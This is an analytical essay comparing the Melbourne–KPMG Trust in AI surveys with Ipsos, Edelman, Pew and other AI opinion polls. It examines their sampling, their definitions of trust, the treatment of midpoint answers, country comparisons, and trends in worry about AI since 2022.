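# The Gillespie and KPMG Trust in AI surveys compared with other AI opinion polls

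## Who runs these surveys, whom do they ask, and what do they mean by trust?

Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and colleagues have run the Trust in AI surveys of public opinion on artificial intelligence since 2020 with KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms. Gillespie is Chair of Trust and Lockey a research fellow at Melbourne Business School, part of the University of Melbourne (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). The most recent study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers 48,340 people in 47 countries.

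Several other organizations poll the public on AI. The market research company Ipsos publishes a yearly AI Monitor, the Pew Research Center surveys attitudes in the United States and abroad, and the public relations firm Edelman runs an annual Trust Barometer. The AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, commissions polls from YouGov on the dangers of AI. Results from different surveys often appear together. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, combines figures from Ipsos, Pew and the Melbourne–KPMG survey in a single chapter. But these pollsters ask different questions and choose their respondents differently, and "trust" can mean trust in a machine in one survey and trust in a government in another. A gap between two surveys' percentages may therefore have little to do with differences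 in opinion.

### The Melbourne–KPMG series

The series began with a survey of Australians in 2020. It expanded to five countries in 2021 and to 17 in late 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Fieldwork for the 47-country survey ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. Each wave surveys new respondents, so the series can show how a country's answers change over time but not which individuals changed their minds.

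As of June 2026, there was no sign of a fifth wave, and Gillespie and colleagues still listed the 2025 study as current on the university's project page. KPMG also publishes other AI surveys, which are easy to mistake for a new wave. *KPMG says AI becomes an everyday work tool for 22%* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on one of these, which surveyed 2,145 senior business leaders in 20 markets and has no bearing on public trust.

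KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells companies advice on adopting and governing AI. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university paid for the 2025 study, and a standing research partnership between the university and KPMG Australia also supported it. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team conducted the research independently, with input from an advisory board of academics and industry experts. The discussion of safeguards relates most directly to KPMG's business. Four in five respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that had safeguards such as human oversight or independent third-party assurance, and KPMG sells assurance. KPMG's commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt the trust figures, but a stronger reason to read the recommendations to business with some care.

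### What the Melbourne researchers mean by trust

Gillespie and colleagues define trust as "a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system", based on positive expectations of how the system will operate. The definition follows older research on trust between people, in which trusting someone means accepting that they could let you down. People make themselves vulnerable to an AI system mainly by acting on its output or giving it personal information.

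Seven questions measure this willingness. Each begins "How willing are you to…" and ends with an action, such as relying on content from an AI system, sharing information about oneself so that the system can perform a task, or simply trusting AI systems. The 7-point answer scale runs from completely unwilling to completely willing, with "neither willing nor unwilling" as its midpoint. The researchers count the top three answers, from "somewhat willing" upward, as trust. They describe people who chose the midpoint or any of the unwilling answers as "wary".

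They measure perceived trustworthiness separately, with nine statements that respondents rate on a 7-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some statements concern ability, such as whether most AI applications produce accurate output. Others concern safe and ethical use, such as whether the applications are secure, fair and respectful of privacy. Trust and perceived trustworthiness are strongly correlated (0.79), but perceived trustworthiness is usually higher. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the gap to the risk involved in trusting. Someone can judge a diagnostic tool accurate without taking any risk, and still not want to share their medical records.

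The object of the trust also differs from one respondent to the next. Before the questions on trust, everyone read a short definition of AI adapted from one by the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of four versions of the questionnaire:

- AI systems in general
- generative AI, which creates text, images and other content on request
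- healthcare AI, which doctors use to inform diagnosis and treatment
- human resources AI, which managers use to inform hiring and promotion

Random assignment makes the four groups comparable, so a difference between trust in healthcare AI and trust in hiring AI reflects how the AI is used rather than who was asked. But splitting the sample means that only about 250 people per country answered each version, and even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

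The headline figure for trust in AI pools all four versions, and roughly half of it comes from the human resources and healthcare versions. Only 21 percent of respondents given the human resources version, and 18 percent of those given the healthcare version, reported any experience of the kind of AI they were rating. The rest had little to go on beyond the survey's descriptions, which explain what each system is for and how it works in fairly benign terms (healthcare AI is "used to improve the diagnosis of disease") and mention no errors or harms. Their answers still have some value, since people form views on plenty of things they have not tried, but they are closer to first impressions than to settled judgments.

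### Whom they reached

The respondents came from research panels provided by Dynata, a large supplier of survey participants. Gillespie and colleagues call these "representative research panels". Pollsters usually call such panels opt-in online panels, because their members signed up to take surveys. Invited members filled in the questionnaire online, in a main language of their country or in English. Between 1,001 and 1,098 people took part in each country.

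The researchers matched each national sample to within 5 percent of official statistics on age, gender and region. To screen out careless answers, they removed people who finished implausibly fast or failed the attention checks. They also removed people who failed one check and showed another sign of carelessness, such as giving the same answer to question after question.

The exceptions they list include eight countries whose samples had too few people over 65 (China, Egypt, Greece, Israel, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia and Türkiye). Of these, Slovenia had the largest gap: 11 percent of its sample was over 65, compared with 27 percent in the population statistics. The Chinese, Egyptian and Nigerian samples were more urban than those countries are. Costa Rica probably belongs on the list too, because people over 65 make up 1 percent of its sample but well over a tenth of its adult population.

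Education is the larger problem. The researchers set no target for it, and while the samples in most advanced economies broadly match the population, those in emerging economies contain too many graduates. In India 87 percent of respondents had a university degree, in Egypt 82 percent, in Nigeria 78 percent and in China 76 percent. Gillespie and colleagues reran their comparisons of countries and economic groups with statistical controls for age and education, and found the same pattern. This is only partly reassuring, because a control for education in India relies on the 130 or so respondents without a degree, all of whom had joined an online survey panel, which most Indians without a degree have not.

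### The other pollsters

Ipsos runs the AI Monitor itself. For the 2026 edition, it surveyed 23,532 people online in 32 countries. It describes 15 of the national samples as more urban, educated or affluent than the country's population. Ipsos earns its money by selling research to companies, so a widely quoted annual survey is good advertising, but it has no obvious stake in whether the public likes AI.

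Edelman's position is more delicate because it is a public relations firm whose clients pay for help with winning trust. Edelman (2026) credits the Barometer to the Edelman Trust Institute, its in-house research arm, and describes the method as 30-minute online interviews. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), the Asia-Pacific edition of the results, includes a playbook for businesses that want to win trust.

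Of these organizations, Pew has the least interest in what its polls find. Its main funder is its parent, the Pew Charitable Trusts, and it takes no policy positions. The AI Policy Institute, at the other extreme, campaigns for government action against the risks of AI and publishes polls to support that case. YouGov interviews the respondents, mostly American voters from its own opt-in panel, while the institute decides what to ask and which results to promote. YouGov also runs its own polls of Americans about AI.

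| Survey | Who runs it and who pays | Countries | Respondents | Mode | Fieldwork | Main question | Answer scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne–KPMG survey | University of Melbourne; KPMG and the university pay | 47 | 48,340 | Online, opt-in panels | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | How willing are you to trust AI, or one use of it? | 7 points with a midpoint; top 3 count as trust |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | Ipsos | 32 | 23,532 | Online | 2026 edition | Do you agree with these statements about AI? | Agree or disagree |
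| Edelman Trust Barometer | Edelman | 28 | 33,938 | Online | Oct–Nov 2025 | How much do you trust each institution to do what is right? | 9 points; top 4 count as trust |
| Pew 25-country survey | Pew Research Center | 25 | 28,333 outside the US; 3,605 and 5,023 in the US | Phone, face to face, or randomly recruited panel | Jan–June 2025 | Does the growing use of AI make you more concerned or more excited? | 3 options, one of them "equally" |
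| AI Policy Institute polls | AI Policy Institute; YouGov interviews | 1 (US) | About 1,000 voters in the first poll | Online, opt-in panel | Repeatedly since 2023 | Views on AI risks and policy proposals | Varies |

The surveys mean different things by "trust". Only Gillespie and colleagues base their main measure on a person's own willingness to depend on an AI system. Edelman's standing question is whether business, government, the media and non-governmental organizations will each "do what is right". Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements such as that products using AI make them nervous, or that companies using AI can be trusted to protect their personal data. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew's report on its 25-country survey, does not cover trust in AI systems. It covers how people feel about AI in daily life and how far they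 trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate it effectively. A person who distrusts chatbots but trusts the government to regulate them could therefore count as distrustful in one survey and trusting in another.

### Opt-in panels and random samples

In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, so that nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Poushter and colleagues used this method. Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries, including Japan, Germany and Canada, and in person in ten others, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. In Australia and the United States, it used panels that are not open to everyone. Pew recruits its American panel by choosing home addresses at random from across the country and inviting people who live there. Many of them then answer online, so not all online surveys are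 opt-in.

People join an opt-in panel themselves, usually for small rewards, and the pollster fills quotas from whoever has joined. Quotas can correct the balance of sex and age, but not of traits without a quota, and in polls about AI the trait that causes trouble is how much time people spend online. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be more excited than concerned about AI, and in every country they were also more likely to have heard a lot about it. An online-only panel will tend to include too many of these people. Random selection has its own weakness, because many of the people whom pollsters select refuse to take part. Pew weights its American answers by education, race, party and other traits to make up for this.

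The two methods can give very different results, as they did in India. When Pew interviewed Indian adults in person in early 2025, fewer than half said they had heard or read even a little about AI. A few weeks earlier, 92 percent of Gillespie and colleagues' Indian respondents had reported using AI tools at least every few months. Both figures cannot be true of the Indian public as a whole, and the Melbourne–KPMG figure describes highly educated Indians who take surveys online. That group numbers many millions and is important to the AI industry, but it is a minority. In rich countries, where nearly everyone is online and the samples' education levels look about right, the distortion is probably much smaller.

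The margins of error that pollsters publish don't account for differences between the pool of people they sample from and the country's population. Edelman quotes 3.3 to 3.7 percentage points per country at the 99 percent confidence level, which matches the textbook formula for a simple random sample: for 1,200 people, 2.58 × √(0.25 / 1,200) ≈ 0.037. The formula covers only how much the result would vary by chance if Edelman repeated the survey with other people from the same pool. In India or Nigeria, the error from differences between the pool and the population is likely to be much larger.

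### Why a "global average" is not the world's opinion

Gillespie and colleagues report that 46 percent of people globally are willing to trust AI systems. Each country supplied about 1,000 respondents, so Estonia, with 1.4 million inhabitants, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 30 advanced economies average 39 percent and the 17 emerging ones 57 percent, which gives an overall average of (30 × 39 + 17 × 57) / 47, or 45.5 percent. If the survey had covered 30 emerging economies and 17 advanced ones, the same attitudes would have produced a global figure of about 50 percent.

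India and China have more than half of the 47 countries' population but only about 4 percent of the respondents. Weighting each country by population would raise the global figure to roughly 60 percent, because trust in both is far above average. That figure would be no more reliable, since it would depend mostly on two samples in which more than three-quarters of respondents are graduates. Gillespie and colleagues also chose the countries partly for their leadership in AI rather than at random, and the list does not include Indonesia, Pakistan or Bangladesh, which together have more than 700 million people.

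The same caution applies to Edelman's 28-country average and Ipsos's 32-country average. Because the lists of countries differ, the averages would differ even if every pollster asked the same question in the same way. Poushter and colleagues instead report the median, which is the middle value of the 25 national percentages. A median is less affected by one extreme country, but it still describes a typical country on Pew's list, not a typical person. The safest comparisons between surveys are therefore within a single country, preferably a rich one.

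Gallup's 2026 World Poll may provide better global figures. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, write that no standardized global data on attitudes to AI exist yet, and that the polling company is collecting some in more than 140 countries. Its partner in the project is Microsoft, which sells AI. Lau and Nugroho expect the questions to be hard to word, because one that makes sense where everybody uses AI can confuse people where few have heard of it.

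## How much do people trust AI, and why do the surveys give different figures?

In the Melbourne–KPMG survey, 46 percent of people were willing to trust AI systems, 35 percent were unwilling, and 19 percent chose the midpoint. Their answers to other questions were more positive, with 58 percent seeing AI systems as trustworthy and 72 percent accepting their use at least moderately. Figures from other pollsters vary even more. In Edelman's polling, 87 percent of people in China trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. Across Pew's 25 countries, a median of 16 percent are more excited than concerned about AI. Some of this spread reflects real differences between countries, but much of it comes from what the pollsters asked and how they counted people who gave middle answers.

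### One survey, several levels of trust

Willingness to trust depends partly on what the AI is for. Gillespie and colleagues found that 52 percent of people were willing to trust healthcare AI, compared with 45 percent for AI in general, 44 percent for generative AI and 42 percent for human resources AI. Healthcare came first in 42 of the 47 countries. The researchers suggest this is because people can see how a better diagnosis would help them and already trust doctors. The pooled figure of 46 percent is almost the same as the one for AI in general, so pooling does little to distort comparisons with polls that ask about AI as a whole.

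Trust also depends on what people would have to do. For healthcare AI, 57 percent were willing to share information with the system, but only 48 percent were willing to rely on its output. Patients routinely share their medical details, but relying on a machine's diagnosis is new.

Perceived trustworthiness has a similar split. About 65 percent agreed that AI systems are accurate and provide a helpful service, but only 52 percent agreed that they are safe, secure and ethically sound. In Finland, half of respondents thought AI systems helpful and a third thought them safe. In the nearest Ipsos question, from the 2025 results that Stanford HAI reprints, 55 percent said they trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias. Although the question uses the word "trust", it measures how fair people think AI is, so it is closer to these judgments than to the 46 percent, which measures willingness to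 depend on AI.

The 72 percent who accept AI include 39 percent who chose "moderately", the middle of a 5-point scale, and only 33 percent who chose "highly" or "completely". So Gillespie and colleagues count the middle answer as acceptance in one question and as wariness in the other. They do this because "moderately" expresses some acceptance, while "neither willing nor unwilling" expresses no willingness. But it exaggerates the contrast between the public's acceptance of AI and its distrust.

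### What to do with people in the middle

The survey's best-known finding is that 54 percent of people are wary about trusting AI. This figure combines the 35 percent who were unwilling to trust it and the 19 percent who were ambivalent, at the midpoint of the scale. Fewer than half were willing, but "wary" suggests caution, and some of the ambivalent group may have had no view. That seems especially likely for hiring and healthcare systems, which most respondents had never come across.

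If the question had no midpoint and the ambivalent 19 percent divided in the same proportions as everyone else, the share willing to trust AI would be 46 / (46 + 35), or 57 percent, and the headline could have been that most people trust AI. The actual share could be anywhere from 46 percent, if all the ambivalent people chose against trust, to 65 percent, if they all chose in favor.

The same calculation helps reconcile the Melbourne–KPMG survey with Ipsos on benefits and risks. In the Melbourne–KPMG survey, 42 percent said the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, 32 percent said the risks outweigh the benefits, and 26 percent said they are balanced. Leaving out the last group gives 42 / (42 + 32), which is again 57 percent. Ipsos asks whether people agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and does not offer "balanced" as an answer. In its 2025 survey,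 which is closer in date to the Melbourne–KPMG fieldwork, 59 percent agreed, compared with 55 percent in 2026.

So 42 percent in one survey and 55 percent in another may describe much the same opinion. The calculation is only illustrative, because the countries and dates differ and nobody knows which way the "balanced" group would have leaned. The Ipsos wording may also raise its figure through acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Gillespie and colleagues' question is less prone to this because its scale runs between two opposing views.

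### Excited, worried, or both

Gillespie and colleagues asked about each emotion separately. On a 5-point scale, 68 percent felt at least moderately optimistic about AI, 61 percent at least moderately worried and 60 percent at least moderately excited. Since 68 and 61 add up to 129, at least 29 percent of respondents must have been both optimistic and worried.

Ipsos also asks about excitement and nervousness separately. In 2026, it found that 51 percent of respondents were excited by products and services using AI and 50 percent were nervous about them. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that these are often the same people.

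Pew asks people to choose whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned, more excited, or equally both. Across 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. No country had more than three in ten people who were mainly excited.

Pew's 16 percent and the Melbourne–KPMG survey's 60 percent can both be right, because someone who is quite excited about AI but slightly more worried about it counts as excited in the Melbourne–KPMG survey and as "more concerned" in Pew's. Pew's question is better for measuring which feeling is stronger, and the Melbourne–KPMG survey's separate questions are better for how common each one is. Pew also asked about the *increased* use of AI, and people can like a technology without wanting more of it in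 their lives.

Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (November 2025) suggests that many people trust AI without embracing its growing use. Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries. Among Americans who said they trusted AI, 43 percent embraced its growing use. In Brazil, 67 percent of all respondents trusted AI, but 35 percent embraced its growing use and 24 percent rejected it.

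### The same countries in different surveys

Edelman asked, "How much do you trust the below technology?" It used its usual 9-point scale, on which the midpoint does not count as trust, and did not say what trusting AI would involve.

| Country | Willing to trust AI (Gillespie and colleagues) | Benefits outweigh risks (Gillespie and colleagues) | Trust AI (Edelman) | More concerned / equally both / more excited (Poushter and colleagues) |
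|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41% | 35% | 32% | 50% / 38% / 10% |
| United Kingdom | 42% | 37% | 36% | 39% / 46% / 13% |
| Germany | 32% | 37% | 39% | 29% / 53% / 17% |
| Japan | 28% | 41% | – | 28% / 55% / 16% |
| South Korea | 44% | 49% | – | 16% / 61% / 22% |
| Brazil | 55% | 44% | 67% | 48% / 37% / 10% |
| India | 76% | 55% | – | 19% / 39% / 16% |
| Nigeria | 79% | 74% | – | 24% / 36% / 20% |
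| China | 68% | 69% | 87% | – |

Among the five countries that Edelman polled, China has by far the highest trust in both surveys, and Brazil has the second highest. Germany is last of the five in the Melbourne–KPMG survey but third in Edelman's poll, ahead of the United Kingdom and the United States. The American figures are nine points apart, which is more than chance would normally produce with samples of 1,000. The difference could come from the wording, the different panels, or the nine months or more between the surveys. Small differences between rich countries in any one survey therefore deserve little weight.

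Brazil's results are the most puzzling. Most Brazilians trust AI according to both Gillespie and colleagues and Edelman, yet in Pew's survey Brazil is among the most concerned countries, almost level with the United States. This is partly because Brazilians both trust AI and worry about it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 75 percent of Brazilians were worried, leaving out the generative AI version to match an earlier survey. Pew's question brings out that worry because it makes people choose between concern and excitement.

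### Do people in emerging economies trust AI more?

The largest divide in the Melbourne–KPMG survey is between emerging economies, where 57 percent of people are willing to trust AI, and advanced economies, where 39 percent are. The two groups differ mainly in their positive feelings about AI. In emerging economies 82 percent feel optimistic and 74 percent excited, compared with 61 and 51 percent in advanced ones. Worry differs much less (56 percent in emerging economies and 64 percent in advanced ones), and concern about specific risks such as hacking and job loss is nearly the same (78 and 79 percent).

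Trust is lowest in Finland, at 25 percent, and Japan, at 28 percent. It is about a third in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Canada and New Zealand. The English-speaking countries stand out more on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Only 30 percent of Australians say they do, the lowest share in all 47 countries, and the figures for New Zealand, Canada and Ireland are only slightly higher. Ipsos found a similar pattern. In its report *The British reserve*, 62 percent of Britons are nervous about products and services using AI, against a 32-country average of 50 percent, and only 29 percent are excited. People in Asia and Latin America are more positive on average. Exceptions include Norway and Spain, where more than half are willing to trust AI, and Poland, an emerging economy where 41 percent are.

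Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, suggest that AI offers people in emerging economies more, relative to what they already have. A diagnostic tool, for example, is worth more where doctors are scarce. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it. We would first need to rule out the possibility that the samples in emerging economies consist of people who are unusually enthusiastic about AI.

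Ipsos asks readers to treat its results from many emerging economies as the views of the more "connected" part of the population. Heavy internet users are keener than average on AI, and Poushter and colleagues also found more excitement among the young and more concern among people with less education. In Israel, for example, 46 percent of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15 percent of those aged 50 and over.

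The gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies remained after the Melbourne researchers controlled for age and education, but the survey's figures give some reason to suspect that highly educated samples still explain part of it. The six emerging economies with the highest trust are Nigeria, India, Egypt, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are also the six with the highest shares of graduates in their samples (at least 74 percent in each). Trust averages 70 percent in these six countries. In the other 11 emerging economies it averages 50 percent, only 11 points above the advanced economies.

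A high share of graduates in a sample does not by itself produce high trust. In South Korea, 73 percent of the sample are graduates, but only 44 percent of the sample are willing to trust AI. Degrees are common there, however, so South Korean graduates are fairly typical of the population, unlike graduates on an Indian or Nigerian survey panel.

Pew's random samples provide a better test. Twenty-three countries, nine of them emerging economies, appear in both surveys. In the Melbourne–KPMG survey, trust averages 58 percent in these emerging economies and 39 percent in the advanced ones, a gap as wide as the one across all 47 countries. Pew's survey shows almost no gap between the same two groups. On average, 16 percent of people in each group are mainly excited about AI, while 32 percent in the emerging economies and 37 percent in the advanced ones are mainly concerned.

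Many people in India, Nigeria and Turkey gave Pew no answer, presumably because they had heard little about AI. This lowers both the excited and the concerned percentages there. Leaving out non-answers in all 25 of Pew's countries brings emerging and advanced economies even closer. In emerging economies, 18 percent of people are mainly excited and 36 percent mainly concerned, compared with 17 and 38 percent in advanced economies.

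The trust gap may still be real. Pew didn't ask about trust, and its survey did not include China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. A simple tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain the Melbourne–KPMG results either, because it should also have led people in emerging economies to report more worry, and they reported less. Pew's figures also support part of the contrast. Concern outweighs excitement by only 3 points in India and 4 in Nigeria, but by 40 in the United States.

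The gap is probably real but smaller than 18 points, and it probably depends heavily on particular countries. Indians and Nigerians do seem less worried about AI than Americans, but it is much less clear that either public as a whole is as enthusiastic as the online samples suggest. In Pew's data, Brazilians are about as concerned as Americans.

### The United States and Japan

Americans look wary of AI in every survey, though to different degrees. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, half of Americans are more concerned than excited, the joint highest share. In Edelman's poll, 49 percent reject the growing use of AI and 17 percent embrace it. Even among Americans aged 18 to 34, only 40 percent trust AI, compared with 59 percent of that age group in the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI found that North American and European countries in the 2025 Ipsos survey generally combined low excitement with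 high nervousness. In the same survey, only 33 percent of Americans expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with a global average of 40 percent.

American wariness appears mildest in the Melbourne–KPMG survey. Americans are slightly more willing to trust AI than the average for advanced economies (41 against 39 percent), although fewer think the benefits outweigh the risks (35 against 38 percent). The surveys use different questions and both random and opt-in samples, so American wariness is unlikely to be a product of any one method, but it is less certain how extreme that wariness is by international standards.

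The difference between the surveys is harder to explain in Japan. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70 percent of Japanese respondents were worried about AI, well above the global figure, and only 37 percent were excited. In the Ipsos surveys, 25 percent were nervous in 2025 and 31 percent in 2026, far below the average. Both pollsters interviewed people online, and the Melbourne–KPMG fieldwork and the 2025 Ipsos survey were only a few months apart, so a sudden change of mood is unlikely to explain the difference.

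Part of the difference may come from the threshold for counting someone as worried. Gillespie and colleagues count everyone who feels at least "moderately" worried, and a moderately worried person might not agree that AI products make them nervous. Pew's results fit this explanation. Only 28 percent of Japanese adults were more concerned than excited, which is close to the Ipsos figures, but another 55 percent were equally concerned and excited. This means 83 percent were at least as concerned as excited, so concern is widespread in Japan even if it usually doesn't outweigh excitement.

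But the threshold can't be the whole explanation. Excluding the generative AI version, average worry on the Melbourne–KPMG survey's 5-point scale was 3.1 in Japan and 3.0 in the United States. If answers had the same spread in both countries, a stricter threshold would lower both figures by about the same amount, and Japanese respondents would still look about as worried as Americans. Response style could explain the difference if Japanese respondents cluster around "moderately" while Americans spread out toward the extremes, because a stricter threshold would then exclude many more of the Japanese.

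Translation may also explain some of the difference. For each language, the Melbourne team had one translator translate the questionnaire and another translate it back into English. This catches errors of meaning but can miss differences in strength, and the Japanese words for "worried" and "nervous" may not be as close as the English ones. The two surveys also asked about different things. "Products and services using AI" may make people think of a phone or a car rather than a system that screens job applicants.

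These explanations are all still hypotheses. Asking the same Japanese sample both questions, and publishing the full distribution of answers, would do much to settle the matter.

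## Is trust in AI falling?

Trust in AI is lower than it was before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, at least in the 17 countries where Gillespie and colleagues have measured it twice. It is harder to say whether trust is still falling. Ipsos and Pew have asked about worry over AI much more often, and most of the increase they found came in one jump that was over by the summer of 2023.

### From 2022 to 2024

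Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52 percent in late 2022 to 43 percent in late 2024. The share who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 percent, and the share who felt at least moderately worried rose from 49 to 62 percent. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, with the largest fall in Japan, from 43 to 21 percent. Worry rose in 15 countries. Excitement grew only in South Korea, from 57 to 75 percent.

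The 43 percent figure and the survey's 46 percent headline figure for trust are different measures, not the same measure at different times. The 43 percent covers only willingness to rely on AI's output, not willingness to share information. It also comes from a richer set of 17 countries, made up of 13 advanced economies plus Brazil, China, India and South Africa.

The average answers changed less than one might expect from these percentages. On the 7-point scale, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0, and perceived trustworthiness from 4.8 to 4.6. Many people's answers are close to the line between "neither willing nor unwilling" and "somewhat willing", so a small shift moves a lot of them across it. Worry changed more, rising from 2.4 to 3.0 on a 5-point scale. That is 15 percent of the scale's range, compared with 5 percent for willingness to rely.

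Because the two surveys used separate samples, chance alone could shift the 17-country averages between them, though rarely by more than a point or two. Results for single countries are less certain. To match the earlier survey, the 2024 figures leave out respondents who answered about generative AI. That leaves about 750 people per country, so a national change of less than about 5 points could easily be chance.

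Because generative AI was left out, the decline is in trust in AI in general or in its use in particular fields such as medicine. Respondents were not asked to rate chatbots, the technology that had changed most in those two years. Some probably had ChatGPT in mind anyway, especially those asked about AI in general.

Two measurements are not enough to distinguish a steady decline from a sudden drop that ended in early 2023. These patterns would lead to quite different forecasts.

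### When worry rose

In nearly every year since its 2022 edition, Ipsos has asked people whether products and services using AI make them nervous. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), based on interviews from November and December 2021, found that an average of 39 percent across 28 countries agreed. Eighteen months later the average was 52 percent across 31 countries, according to Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023), the largest rise of any attitude to AI in the survey. The average has hardly changed since. It was 53 percent in 2025, according to Carmichael's *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), and 50 percent in 2026.

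The countries Ipsos surveys change from year to year, so trends within single countries are a useful check. In the United States, nervousness was 52 percent in late 2021 and has stayed at 63 or 64 percent since 2023. In Australia, it rose from 51 percent to 69 percent in 2023, which Ipsos's *Australians most nervous globally about AI* describes as the highest of any country surveyed. Japan is an exception to the plateau, as nervousness there rose 6 points between 2025 and 2026.

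Pew's American surveys narrow down the timing. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52 percent were by the start of August 2023. About two-thirds of that increase was matched by a fall in the share who felt both equally, and the rest by a fall in the share who were more excited than concerned. In the four surveys from 2023 to 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited has stayed between 50 and 52 percent.

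| Measure | Last figure before 2023 | First figure after | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, 17 countries (Gillespie and colleagues) | 49% (late 2022) | 62% (late 2024) | – |
| Nervous, all countries surveyed (Ipsos) | 39% (late 2021) | 52% (2023) | 50% (2026) |
| Nervous, United States (Ipsos) | 52% (late 2021) | 63–64% (2023) | 63–64% (2026) |
| More concerned than excited, United States (Pew Research Center) | 38% (Dec 2022) | 52% (July–Aug 2023) | 52% (June 2026) |

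Pew worded its question slightly differently in 2021, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the result that year was 37 percent, almost the same as in 2022. So the change in wording probably made little difference, and the wording stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, when the result jumped.

The Melbourne–KPMG results fit this timing, because the two waves, in late 2022 and late 2024, fall on either side of the jump. They would show the increase Gillespie and colleagues found if worry rose sharply in early 2023 and then stayed level. Worry in their survey and nervousness in the Ipsos survey both rose by 13 points, although the exact match is partly luck because the surveys asked different questions and covered different countries.

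This argument is about worry, and neither Ipsos nor Pew regularly asks people how willing they are to rely on AI, so nobody knows whether trust also dropped in early 2023 or fell gradually over the two years. I think an early drop is more likely than not on this evidence, but only another Melbourne–KPMG wave could show whether trust has since leveled off. We also can't use the timing to separate the effect of using chatbots from that of the news coverage and public warnings about AI in the same months.

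### Have people come to see less benefit in AI?

The Gillespie and Ipsos surveys disagree on whether perceived benefit has fallen, and differences in timing can't explain the disagreement. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks fell from 50 to 41 percent, with declines in 15 of the 17 countries. In the Ipsos surveys, agreement that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52 percent in late 2021 to 59 percent in 2025, then fell to 55 percent in 2026.

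Part of the Ipsos increase comes from adding countries to the survey. Ipsos added Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore after 2021, and Stanford HAI counts Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic. If 80 percent of people in each of the three agreed, adding them to the original 28 countries would raise the average from 52 to (28 × 52 + 3 × 80) / 31, or about 55 percent. That would account for nearly half of the rise to 2025 and all of the rise to 2026, but the Ipsos surveys would still show no decline.

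Differences in the questions may explain the rest of the difference between the surveys. Gillespie and colleagues found no change in the benefits people expected from AI in most of the 17 countries, but concern about its risks rose in nine countries and fell in none. In the Netherlands, it rose from 67 to 85 percent. The balance between expected benefits and risks therefore seems to have shifted because people saw more risk. The Ipsos question about the "drawbacks" of products and services may not capture that change.

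### Brazil

Brazil's results are the hardest to reconcile with the timing argument. In the Melbourne–KPMG survey, the share of Brazilians who were worried rose from 49 to 75 percent, the share willing to rely on AI fell from 67 to 53 percent, and the share who think the benefits outweigh the risks fell from 71 to 44 percent. In the Ipsos surveys, 35 percent of Brazilians were nervous in late 2021 and 41 percent in 2026, with no rise since 2023.

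Both surveys are consistent with an increase before mid-2023 and none afterward, but the measured rise was 26 points in one and 6 points in the other.

As with Japan, the cutoff for counting someone as worried could explain much of the difference, if many Brazilians went from "slightly" to "moderately" worried. A small change in the average answer can move many people across a cutoff. For example, the share of Brazilians who saw more benefits than risks fell by 27 percentage points, but the average answer only fell from 5.0 to 4.5 on a 7-point scale, where 4 means that benefits and risks are balanced.

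The kind of people on the Brazilian panel may also have changed. The share of Brazilian respondents reporting at least moderate knowledge of AI rose from 38 to 63 percent, while the 17-country average did not change. But people who know more about AI tend to be more positive about it, so a better-informed sample should have been less worried. Brazilians are very likely more uneasy about AI than they were before ChatGPT, but the 26-point change probably overstates how many changed their minds.

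### Young Americans

Pew's flat national figure since 2023 hides large movements in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break down the share who are more concerned than excited by age:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
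| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Every age group became more concerned in 2023. Since 2024, concern has risen another 16 points among adults under 30 and fallen 9 points among those aged 50 to 64. The share of under-30s who are mainly excited has dropped from 25 percent in 2021 to 11 percent now. Young Americans used to be the least concerned age group and are now more concerned than people in their fifties.

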